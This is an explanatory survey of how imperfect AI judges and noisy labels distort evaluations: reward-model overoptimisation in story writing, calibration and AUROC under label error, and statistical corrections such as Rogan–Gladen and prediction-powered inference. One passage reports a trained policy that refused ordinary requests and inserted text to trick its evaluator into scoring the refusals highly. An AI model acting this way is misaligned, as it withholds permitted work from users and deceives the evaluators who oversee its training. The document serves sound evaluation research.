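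The results do not show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training policies, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and that could have affected the policies too. Answer-only judges learned by copying the gold evaluator's answers, while reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers.

### Resemblance to the reference

Raychev and colleagues warn that the answer-only judges may have won partly because they resemble the gold evaluator, which is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model trained with the same method as the judges.

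Suppose the gold evaluator and the answer-only judges overrate stories with a twist in the last line, while the reasoning judges overrate long descriptions. Each policy learns to write what its own judge overrates, and readers dislike both kinds of story equally. The gold evaluator would still score the stories with twists higher. More test stories would not remove this error, because the gold evaluator shares it with the answer-only judges.

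Reward models seem to inherit preferences from the models they start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found consistent differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open models. The differences remained when the researchers trained reward models from both families on the same preference data. But a shared family cannot by itself explain why answer-only judges won, because the reasoning judges are Qwen3 models too. The shared answer format and training method are the more likely source of an unfair advantage.

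An experiment with a different gold evaluator produced the opposite ranking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model, as the gold evaluator and Qwen3 models as the proxies. Policies trained with answer-only judges eventually received low gold scores, while those trained with reasoning judges received very high ones.

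The reasoning judges succeeded only if they had learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning. Those that had learned only from the evaluator's final scores failed in the same way as the answer-only judges. This fits the idea that the judge most like the gold evaluator performs best, but doesn't prove it, because the two studies also differ in their tasks and training methods.

Raychev and colleagues ran a small check with another judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It compared stories from the best-rated samples in two settings and preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases (52.5%, 95% interval 42% to 63%). The researchers call this inconclusive because the interval includes 50%.

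The result is still well below what the gold ratings imply. In those ratings, the answer-only policies led by 135 and 269 Elo points in these two settings, equivalent to winning about 60 of the 80 comparisons. Some of the difference may come from choosing each policy's highest-rated sample, which tends to exaggerate ratings, or from the second judge being noisier. Much of the advantage may also be specific to the gold evaluator. If so, a preference shared by answer-only Qwen3 models would not obviously explain it, because the second judge is also one of those models.

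The researchers suggest comparing the gold evaluator with the Qwen3 model it came from, on human-written stories and on stories from early and late in training. If the two agreed more on the late stories, the gold evaluator might be falling back on its original preferences when it reads unfamiliar text. The answer-only judges could be doing the same.

A more direct test would be to train a second gold evaluator on the same Reddit votes, have it reason before answering, and repeat the experiment with its labels. If each gold evaluator favoured the judges that share its format, resemblance would probably explain the answer-only judges' advantage. If answer-only judges won under both evaluators, it would be harder to attribute their advantage to resemblance. Using a gold evaluator from another model family would test whether the result is specific to Qwen3.

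Even then, only people could show which stories readers prefer. If readers preferred one policy's stories 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Collecting that many comparisons is affordable for two finished policies, but not for 750 samples.

### Why 79% agreement says little about optimised stories

The gold evaluator agreed with Reddit votes 79% of the time on pairs of human-written stories with a clear winner. The policies write different kinds of stories, which keep changing during training. As with safety judges, the evaluator's accuracy may not carry over to these new texts.

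Fein and colleagues tested this with a smaller reward model, trained on the same Reddit dataset, that agreed with the votes on 78% of human-written pairs. They had it rank 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked people to compare its top choice with its bottom choice. People chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. Individual readers disagree more than vote totals do, which probably explains part of the drop. But the drop occurred even though the two stories were from opposite ends of the model's ranking and no policy had yet trained against it.

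Training a policy against a reward model can make the reward model less reliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how often a proxy reward model agreed with its gold evaluator on responses from policies in training. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the responses resembled the proxy's training data, but only 58.1% when they did not, and the unfamiliar responses became more common as training went on. The study compares two models, but a gold evaluator trained on people's votes could likewise diverge from people's judgments on unfamiliar responses.

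A test on ordinary stories can also miss a weakness that training later makes common. Suppose the gold evaluator greatly overrates a trick that appears in one of every 10,000 human-written stories. A test set of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of not containing the trick, so the weakness would hardly affect the 79%. But if a proxy learns the same weakness, a policy trained by that proxy could use the trick in nearly every story.

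The trained policies became repetitive. In one setting that Raychev and colleagues examined, 94% of the stories in the answer-only policy's best-rated sample had the same opening line. The gold evaluator compares only two stories for one prompt at a time, so it could not detect repetition across prompts. Someone who read several of the stories would quickly notice it.

The high gold scores in the study by Liu and colleagues reflect a more serious failure. The researchers read more than 100 responses from one high-scoring policy and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, such as writing an essay about good habits, and added text that misled the evaluator into approving the refusal. Few people who asked for an essay would prefer a refusal. The evaluator still gave high scores after the researchers added instructions warning it about the trick.

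GPT-4.1, a second OpenAI model, also missed the problem. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, it preferred the same policy's responses over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

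## Calibration studies and the errors of correctness labels

A calibration study tests whether an AI system is less confident when it is wrong. Researchers ask it questions with known answers and record its confidence in each reply. A text-matching rule or an AI judge then marks each reply right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. Finally, the researchers check how well the confidence predicts the marks.

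The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a percentage. Researchers can also multiply the probabilities the model gave to each word it wrote. *Semantic entropy* measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right.

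### Label errors in a calibration curve

A *calibration curve* groups answers by confidence and plots the share marked right in each group. Suppose a judge marks 5% of wrong answers right and 10% of right answers wrong. When a perfectly calibrated model gives 95% confidence to 100 answers, 95 of them are right. On average, the judge marks 85.5 of the right answers and 0.25 of the five wrong ones as right, so the model appears 85.75% accurate and therefore overconfident. Among 100 answers with 5% confidence, the judge marks 4.5 of the five right answers and 4.75 of the 95 wrong ones as right, for a total of 9.25, so the model looks underconfident.

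These errors can also hide real miscalibration. A model that assigns 86% confidence to answers that are right 95% of the time would look almost perfectly calibrated. A developer who adjusted the first model to fit the judge's marks would make its calibration worse.

Wrong labels change the measured accuracy but not the confidence, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out. An evaluator can therefore recover a group's true accuracy from its average error rates, without knowing which labels are wrong. In the example, (85.75% − 5%)/0.85 = 95%. The next section explains how to estimate such rates from human labels. The error rates may differ between groups, because a fluent wrong answer can mislead both the model and the judge. The judge would then mark a larger share of wrong answers as right at high confidence than at low confidence.

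### Label errors in AUROC

Many measures of uncertainty are not probabilities, so they have no calibration curve. Researchers usually score them by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect measure scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5.

In practice, a study compares an answer marked right with an answer marked wrong. Let PPV be the share of "right" marks that are correct, NPV the share of "wrong" marks that are correct, and A the true AUROC. Assume that the judge's errors are independent of the uncertainty, both among truly right answers and among truly wrong ones. Each of the two marks may be correct or incorrect, so there are four possible cases.

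| The answer marked right is really | The answer marked wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first has lower uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | PPV × NPV | A |
| Right | Right | PPV × (1 − NPV) | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − PPV) × NPV | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (PPV + NPV − 1)(A − 0.5).

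If PPV is 0.9, NPV is 0.8 and the true AUROC is 0.80, the measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.71.

Santilli and colleagues derive an equivalent formula in an appendix to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They write in the main text that independent errors leave AUROC "noisy but *unbiased*", but correctly state in the appendix that these errors bias it toward 0.5. The ranking of methods scored on the same answers stays the same as long as PPV and NPV add up to more than 1, because each method's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor. A second method with a true AUROC of 0.75 would measure 0.675, still below the first method's 0.71. But the gap between them shrinks from 0.05 to 0.035, so a study would need about twice as many answers to detect it.

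The factor differs between models, which can make a more accurate model look worse at recognising its own mistakes. With the judge from the calibration example, if two models both have a true AUROC of 0.80, the one that is right on 50% of questions has a measured AUROC of 0.76. The one that is right on 90% has a measured AUROC of only 0.65, because nearly half of its answers marked wrong are really right.

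### Answer length

Label errors can change the ranking of uncertainty methods if the errors are related to the methods' scores. Santilli and colleagues tested for this with eight uncertainty methods, four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They labelled the answers with seven *correctness functions*, which are rules or models used to judge whether an answer is right. They found that the best-ranked methods depended on which function they used.

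Answer length was one cause of labelling errors. ROUGE-L, a common correctness function, finds the longest sequence of words that a reply and the reference answer share. Its F1 version combines the fractions of the reference and of the reply that this sequence covers. If the reference answer is "Paris", the reply "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference. Some studies use a cut-off of 0.3, which marks this correct sentence wrong.

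Some uncertainty methods also penalise length. If a model gives each word a probability of 0.9, a one-word reply has a probability of 0.9 and a six-word reply 0.53, so the method rates the longer reply as more uncertain. If ROUGE-L then marks that reply wrong when it is correct, the evaluation counts the method's high uncertainty as a successfully detected mistake.

Counting the words or characters in a reply was a competitive way to estimate uncertainty when the researchers labelled answers by word overlap or similarity of meaning, but it came last when AI judges supplied the labels. The researchers also had four people check each of 450 answers, and the labels from the two AI judges matched theirs most closely. This supports the recommendation to use AI judges, although one model wrote all 450 answers. The people judged only whether a reply meant the same as the reference answer, so the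 check would not reveal mistakes in the reference answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a similar problem when it compared correctness labels from ROUGE-L with labels from GPT-4o-mini. For one model's answers to search questions, *perplexity*, which measures how improbable the average word was, had an AUROC of 0.852 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the GPT-4o-mini labels. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure, but dividing by the higher one, as is usual, gives 31%. On the same answers, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell only from 0.836 to 0.729, which moved it from fourth place to first.

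Independent errors cannot explain this. They would have shrunk every method's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, but semantic entropy kept 68% of its distance and perplexity kept 24%. At least one set of labels must contain errors related to the uncertainty scores, and a human check suggests that ROUGE-L was the main problem. People agreed that an answer was wrong for only 40% of those ROUGE-L marked wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge marked wrong. The check deliberately included answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary answers.

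### Shared errors from AI judges

An AI judge can reintroduce shared error if the uncertainty method depends on the same model. Santilli and colleagues warn about this in their limitations, and the risk applies to one of their own probes, which they trained on labels from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and then scored using the same model as a judge. If that judge tends to accept answers with the right surname and the wrong first name, the probe can learn to give those answers high confidence and score better for doing so. Scoring the probe against human labels would show whether this happened.

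Software can make it easy to create this overlap by accident. *UQLM* (2025) describes a package in which one or more AI models rate how likely an answer is to be correct, and the rating is used as the confidence score. A researcher who used the same model to mark the answers would partly be measuring the model's agreement with itself.

Even a small number of shared errors can distort AUROC. Suppose half of all answers are right and the confidence scores contain no information, so the true AUROC is 0.5. A judge marks everything in the most confident tenth right and everything in the least confident tenth wrong, and makes no other mistakes. It mislabels only 10% of the answers, but the measured AUROC is 0.68. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) shows that with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, mislabeling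 a share p of them can shift AUROC by at most 2p. The shift here is 0.18, close to the limit of 0.20. Random errors on 10% of labels would leave a useless method at 0.5 and lower a perfect one to 0.90.

Judges also have preferences that could affect calibration studies. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers too highly compared with human ratings, even after the researchers allowed for answer length. A judge with this bias could mark more of its own wrong answers right, which could hide its overconfidence. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that when people called two responses a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. That judge was comparing the quality of two responses, so the preference may be weaker when a judge only compares a short reply with a reference answer.

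Researchers can also favour a method through their choice of correctness function. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, deliberately picked the function that made each method look best. Perplexity then ranked in the top three in 44.4% of tests, up from 12.5%, and even answer length did so in 56%, up from 31%.

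They recommend computing AUROC separately with several judges and prompts and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's score could reach 0.04, which is as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved this. But they estimated the reduction by resampling from their own pool of judges, which cannot reveal an error that the whole pool shares. They also suggest avoiding judges by using tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the answer exactly.

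### Questions with computed answers

Amit and colleagues followed this second approach in SALT, a benchmark that needs no judge. A program generates long tasks, such as multiplying two matrices or listing every animal in a passage in order, and computes the only correct answer. It then marks each number or word in a model's answer by exact comparison.

In a study of more than 50 models, reasoning made models more accurate but worse at giving their right answers more confidence than their wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. If an AI judge had labelled the answers, its errors could have produced this pattern, because label errors lower measured AUROC more for accurate models. The study used exact labels, which makes that explanation unlikely. The size of the effect is less clear, because the main text gives a 23.3% fall in AUROC, while an appendix gives a median fall of about 5% for reasoning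 models.

Exact labels still depend on a definition of correctness. SALT compares answers position by position, so if the correct list is "cat, dog, horse, owl" and a model writes "dog, horse, owl", all three words count as wrong. Amit and colleagues defend this by arguing that a correct value in the wrong row of a matrix is often as harmful as a wrong value, which is reasonable for matrices but less so for lists like this one.

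How far the results apply to other questions is also uncertain. The ranking of confidence measures on SALT agreed fairly well with the one on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only weakly with the one on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. A study of trivia or medical questions may still need a judge.

### Testing the calibration measure

The usual summary of a calibration curve is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and measured accuracy across the groups, weighted by the number of answers in each. If the perfectly calibrated model in the first example gave half its answers 95% confidence and half 5%, the judge's errors alone would produce an ECE of 6.75 percentage points, no matter how many answers the study collected.

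ECE is also too high in small samples, even when every label is correct, because chance gaps in either direction add to it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 50% confidence. It will rarely get exactly 50 right, and the gap between its accuracy and its confidence will average about 4 percentage points. Splitting the answers into four groups of 25 raises the average gap to about 8 points, while 10,000 answers in a single group would reduce it to 0.4.

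Simulated data are well suited to measuring this bias, because the researcher sets the true probabilities and the claim is only about how the measure behaves. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted one curve to the distribution of a classifier's confidence scores and another to the relation between confidence and accuracy. Together, the curves determine the true calibration error. They then simulated results from the curves, computed ECE as usual and compared it with the true value.

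The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which have no real error for the chance gaps to offset. Groups with equal numbers of answers gave less biased results than the usual groups of equal width. In a separate simulation, detecting a true calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500 answers, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably.

Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a new measure, which uses the largest number of groups for which measured accuracy still rises with confidence. When used to choose between ways to recalibrate ten classifiers, it matched the best choice according to the fitted curves for seven of them, while ordinary ECE did so for three. This comparison also has a shared-error problem, because the researchers allowed only fitted curves in which accuracy rises with confidence, which the new measure also assumes. The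 new measure might do less well on a model whose accuracy falls at very high confidence. The finding that ordinary ECE is too high for perfectly calibrated models does not depend on this assumption.

Small samples remain common. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) compared an AI model's ECE under different amounts of reasoning, using about 40 to 50 valid answers for each. The ECE was 0.044 with no reasoning and 0.050 with a medium amount, and the researchers say they cannot distinguish the two. Neither figure is strong evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated model that gave 45 answers, each with 90% confidence, would have an average ECE of 0.036.

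ECE's upward bias matters less when a model is badly calibrated. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), average ECE rose only from 0.240 with 500 examples to 0.263 with 50. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also reports average confidence minus average accuracy. This difference has no upward bias because chance errors in opposite directions cancel, but real overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel too.

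### Testing Bayesian software

Simulation can also test the software that produces probabilities. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for an unknown quantity, and updates it with data to get a *posterior*. For most realistic models, software can only approximate the posterior, usually by drawing samples from it, and nobody knows the exact posterior to compare the samples with.

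*Simulation-based calibration* avoids the need for an exact answer. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out the procedure, which works as follows for a coin with an unknown chance of heads:

1. Draw a true chance of heads from the prior, such as 0.62.
2. Simulate 20 flips of a coin with that chance.
3. Give the flips to the software and ask for 99 samples from the posterior.
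4. Count how many of the samples are below 0.62. The count is the rank of the true value, from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat many times, with a new true value each time.

If the software works, all 100 ranks are equally likely and a histogram of them is roughly flat. If its posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls outside them too often and the ranks pile up at both ends. If they are too wide, the ranks pile up in the middle. If the samples are usually too low, too many of the ranks are high.

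The test needs many true values because a single one can mislead. Correct software will sometimes give a posterior far from the true value when the data are unusual, and faulty software that always gives a very wide posterior will seem correct because that posterior includes the true value.

Software can produce a flat histogram and still be wrong. A program that ignored the flips and returned random draws from the prior would pass, because the true value is also a random draw from the prior. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy that ranks a quantity calculated from both the data and the unknown value, such as the probability of the observed flips. The original test can also miss errors that cancel out or that affect only a small part of the prior.

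Säilynoja and colleagues therefore propose a version that focuses on values consistent with the real data. It draws the true values from the posterior that the software gave for those data, simulates further data, and checks whether the software correctly handles the old and new data together. In one of their examples, it found an error that the original test missed even after many repetitions.

Neither version tests whether the model fits the real world, as Talts and colleagues say of the original. Suppose the real coin alternates between heads and tails. The software and the simulation that tests it both assume that flips are independent, so the histogram is flat even though the model is wrong.

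A *posterior predictive check* can reveal such a problem by comparing real data with data simulated from the fitted model. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a failed check does not show whether the model or the software is at fault, and that a pass does not prove that both are right. The result also depends on what the analyst compares. The magician's coin gives 10 heads in 20 flips, which looks normal, but it switches sides 19 times, while a fair coin with independent flips would switch 9.5 times on average.

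## Correcting results with a small set of trusted labels

An evaluator can use a few hundred human labels to correct an AI judge's results on thousands of answers. People label a sample of the answers the judge has labelled, and the evaluator measures how the two sets of labels differ and adjusts the judge's overall result. This corrects an average, such as the share of answers that are right, but does not show which of the judge's labels are wrong.

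Suppose a system answers 50% of questions correctly, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so the measured accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. If a second system answers 60% correctly, its measured accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, so a 10-point improvement is measured as 6 points.

### Two ways to correct the average

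If θ is the true accuracy and p is the accuracy that the judge reports, then

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This formula is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It gives (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.50 for the first system and 0.36/0.6 = 0.60 for the second. Unlike the correction for precision described earlier, it also accounts for right answers that the judge marks wrong.

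The denominator, which statisticians call *Youden's J*, is the share of right answers that the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The judge shrinks the gap between the two systems by this factor, from 10 points to 6. If J is 0, the judge's labels carry no information about which answers are right, and no correction is possible.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's score without separate error rates. Suppose people label 200 of the first system's answers and mark 100 of them right. The judge passes 90 of those and 30 of the other 100, so it overstates accuracy on this sample by (120 − 100)/200 = 0.10. Subtracting this from the reported 0.60 gives 0.50. If the 200 answers are a random sample of the ones being evaluated, the result is correct on average, however bad the judge is.

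A tuned version of the method gives less weight to a poor judge. It starts with the accuracy that people found in the trusted sample and adds

λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the trusted sample).

Suppose the judge passes 62% of the trusted sample but 60% of the other answers. The trusted sample probably contains slightly too many right answers, so the method lowers the estimate. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, while at λ = 0 the judge's labels have no effect. If the judge has labelled a very large number of answers, the best value is λ = Jθ(1 − θ)/(p(1 − p)). In this example that is 0.625, which lowers the estimate by 0.625 × 2 = 1.25 points.

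### How many human labels the judge saves

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table applies its formulas to the first system, assuming the judge labels so many answers that only the human labels limit precision.

| Method | Variance times number of human labels | 95% margin with 200 human labels | Human labels needed for a margin of 5 points |
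|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.250 | ±6.9 points | 384 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.417 | ±8.9 points | 640 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.190 | ±6.0 points | 292 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.156 | ±5.5 points | 240 |

With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs more human labels than an evaluation without a judge. It uses the trusted sample only to estimate the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence of the system's accuracy. It then divides by J, which magnifies any error in those rates. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples the correction always has a higher variance than ordinary prediction-powered inference, unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that for yes/no labels no standard method has a lower variance than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference.

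In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction and work out when it requires fewer human labels than human evaluation alone. If the system being evaluated is right half the time and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 to reduce the number of human labels needed. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' responses, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

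The same paper gives a case in which about 200 human labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide, but its formula gives a number closer to 360. Even that case is favourable. The judge marks 30% of answers correct, the same share it would mark correct if every answer were wrong, so the interval is cut off at zero, which makes it narrower. Choosing how many right and wrong answers to label can also reduce the number of labels needed, but only by about 4% in the running example, even with the best split.

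Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. For each pair, they used about 40 to 50 votes as the trusted sample and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with the tuned version. But the 40 to 50 votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. Using the judges therefore seems to have saved no human labels, which is unsurprising given that their J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

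There is also a limit on what any correction can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than a factor of

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. In the running example ρ² is 0.375, so the factor is 1.6, which is how the tuned method gets from 384 labels to 240. Having the judge label more answers would not reduce the number further.

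If the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the system is right, ρ² (the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the true labels) is at most 0.5, so the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half. For example, suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. The judge marks all 100 wrong answers as wrong, but also marks 100 right answers as wrong. It is correct 90% of the time, the same as the system, and reduces the number of human labels needed by only 44%.

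A judge that agrees with the true labels at a high rate may still not reduce how many trusted labels are needed. If 90% of a system's answers are correct, a judge that passes every answer will agree with the true labels 90% of the time, but its labels will give no information about which answers are correct.

The limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as judge saved less than half of the human labels, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, using GPT-4 as judge came close to saving half in some cases but never reached it. The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering, for example because the judge has an answer key. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could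 in principle save three quarters of the human labels.

### Error rates borrowed from another system

Labelling a new trusted sample for every system is expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result. Prediction-powered inference is unsuitable for this because the judge's average error depends on the system's accuracy. The judge overestimates the first system's accuracy by 0.10 and estimates the second's at 0.66. Subtracting 0.10 from 0.66 gives 0.56, but the second system's true accuracy is 0.60.

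The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct result here because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the trusted sample and the test have different shares of right answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

But the judge's error rates may differ between systems. Suppose the second system is also right 50% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge's specificity is only 0.6. The judge's score is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, which makes the second system look 5 points better than the first. Correcting this score with the first system's error rates gives (0.65 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.58, which increases the false lead to 8 points. Labelling more of the first system's answers would not help, because the measured rates are already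 correct for that system.

The correction divides the 5-point error by J, so the resulting error grows as J falls. With a J of 0.2, the 5-point error would become 25 points.

An example from Dorner and colleagues shows how low a judge's specificity can fall. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and marks other systems against its own answers. System A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and system B gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. Whenever either system is wrong, the judge is also wrong and, with only two options, gives the same answer. It therefore marks 95 of A's answers right and only 90 of B's, although B is better. Because it never marks a wrong answer from either system as wrong, its specificity is 0 for both, which an evaluator could not infer from its 80% accuracy.

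*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a severe example with real models. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead under each method, with 95% intervals. A negative number means Qwen appeared better.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
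| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using one pair of error rates for both models therefore made an already wrong result much worse, and the narrow interval made it look reliable. Separate rates removed the false confidence but gave intervals too wide to be useful. Tuned prediction-powered inference was the only method to put the right model ahead, although it exaggerated the lead. The method is unbiased when the trusted sample is random, so the exaggeration may be due to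 chance differences between the labelled questions and the rest.

Fiedler suggests comparing the judge's J for the two models before sharing error rates between them. This check requires human labels for both models, which reduces the labeling saved by sharing, and the shared correction can still be wrong when the models pass. On the mathematics questions, the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, and both intervals for that gap excluded zero.

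### Reporting bias and uncertainty together

A narrow interval around an uncorrected result can be misleading because it reflects only the number of answers the judge labelled. In the running example, if the judge labels 10,000 answers, the usual 95% interval is 59% to 61%, but the true value is 50%. An interval for the corrected result also has to include the uncertainty about the judge's errors, which is usually larger than the uncertainty from sampling answers.

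Fiedler recommends that reports name the correction, state whether the trusted labels came from the same system, and explain what the interval covers. They should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with an interval for each. In the running example with 200 human labels, a report could give a raw result of 60% and a corrected result of 50%, with an interval of 44.5% to 55.5%. It would also give the judge's sensitivity as 0.90 (0.83 to 0.94) and its specificity as 0.70 (0.60 to 0.78). If J is low or differs between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

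### Limits on the judge's error rates

When there are very few human labels, estimates of a judge's error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by keeping the error rates within limits set by the trusted sample. The method estimates these rates together with the system's failure rate, choosing the values that make the observed human and judge labels most probable. If people mark 10 responses as failures and the judge catches 9 of them, the default limits on its sensitivity are 0.71 and 0.94.

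These limits are 75% intervals, so the true rate will sometimes fall outside them. This introduces a small bias, but the estimates vary less from one trusted sample to another. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods that used all the responses together. Adding 10% more human labels would give about the same improvement. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and setting separate limits for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarcest.

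Shen and colleagues also analysed the effect of assuming exact values for the judge's error rates. The estimate keeps improving as the judge labels more responses if those values are right, but wrong values cause a bias that more labels never remove. When failures are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. If 5% of responses are failures, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate shifts the result 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. Their analysis does not cover limits estimated from the same human labels, although the method estimates them that way in practice.

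### A corrected Brier score

A forecaster's score can be corrected in a similar way when some recorded outcomes are wrong. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, requires the corrected score to equal, on average, the score the forecaster would have received against the true outcomes.

Let f be the forecast, x the true outcome and y the recorded one, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event. Since x² = x, the true Brier score is

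(f − x)² = f² + (1 − 2f)x.

The evaluator does not know x but can estimate it from y. If the false-positive rate is a and the false-negative rate is b, the average of y for a given x is a + (1 − a − b)x. The average of (y − a)/(1 − a − b) is therefore exactly x, and putting this in place of x gives

corrected score = f² + (1 − 2f)(y − a)/(1 − a − b).

The corrected score has only two possible values for each forecast, one for y = 1 and one for y = 0. Ferro's requirement gives two equations for them, one for each true outcome. If a + b is not 1, these equations have only one solution, so no other formula meets the requirement for the Brier score.

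In the earlier example with a = 0.02 and b = 0.10, a forecast of 3% scored better than the correct forecast of 1%. The correction ranks the two forecasts correctly in expectation. The expected corrected scores are 0.0099 for the 1% forecast and 0.0103 for the 3% forecast, the same as with perfect records.

The correction makes scores noisier. When the record shows an event, the corrected score for the 1% forecast is 1.09. When it doesn't, the score is −0.02, which is lower than any ordinary Brier score can be. Detecting the difference between these two forecasts would take about 3.6 times as many questions as with perfect records.

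Small mistakes in the assumed error rates also matter when events are rare. If the evaluator thought that a was 0.01 instead of 0.02, the forecast with the best expected score would be 2.1% instead of 1%. Ferro's examples include tornadoes and aircraft icing, for which accurate records are hard to get. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* describes an earlier correction for such forecasts, which takes the error rates from gold-standard data or from experts' opinions.

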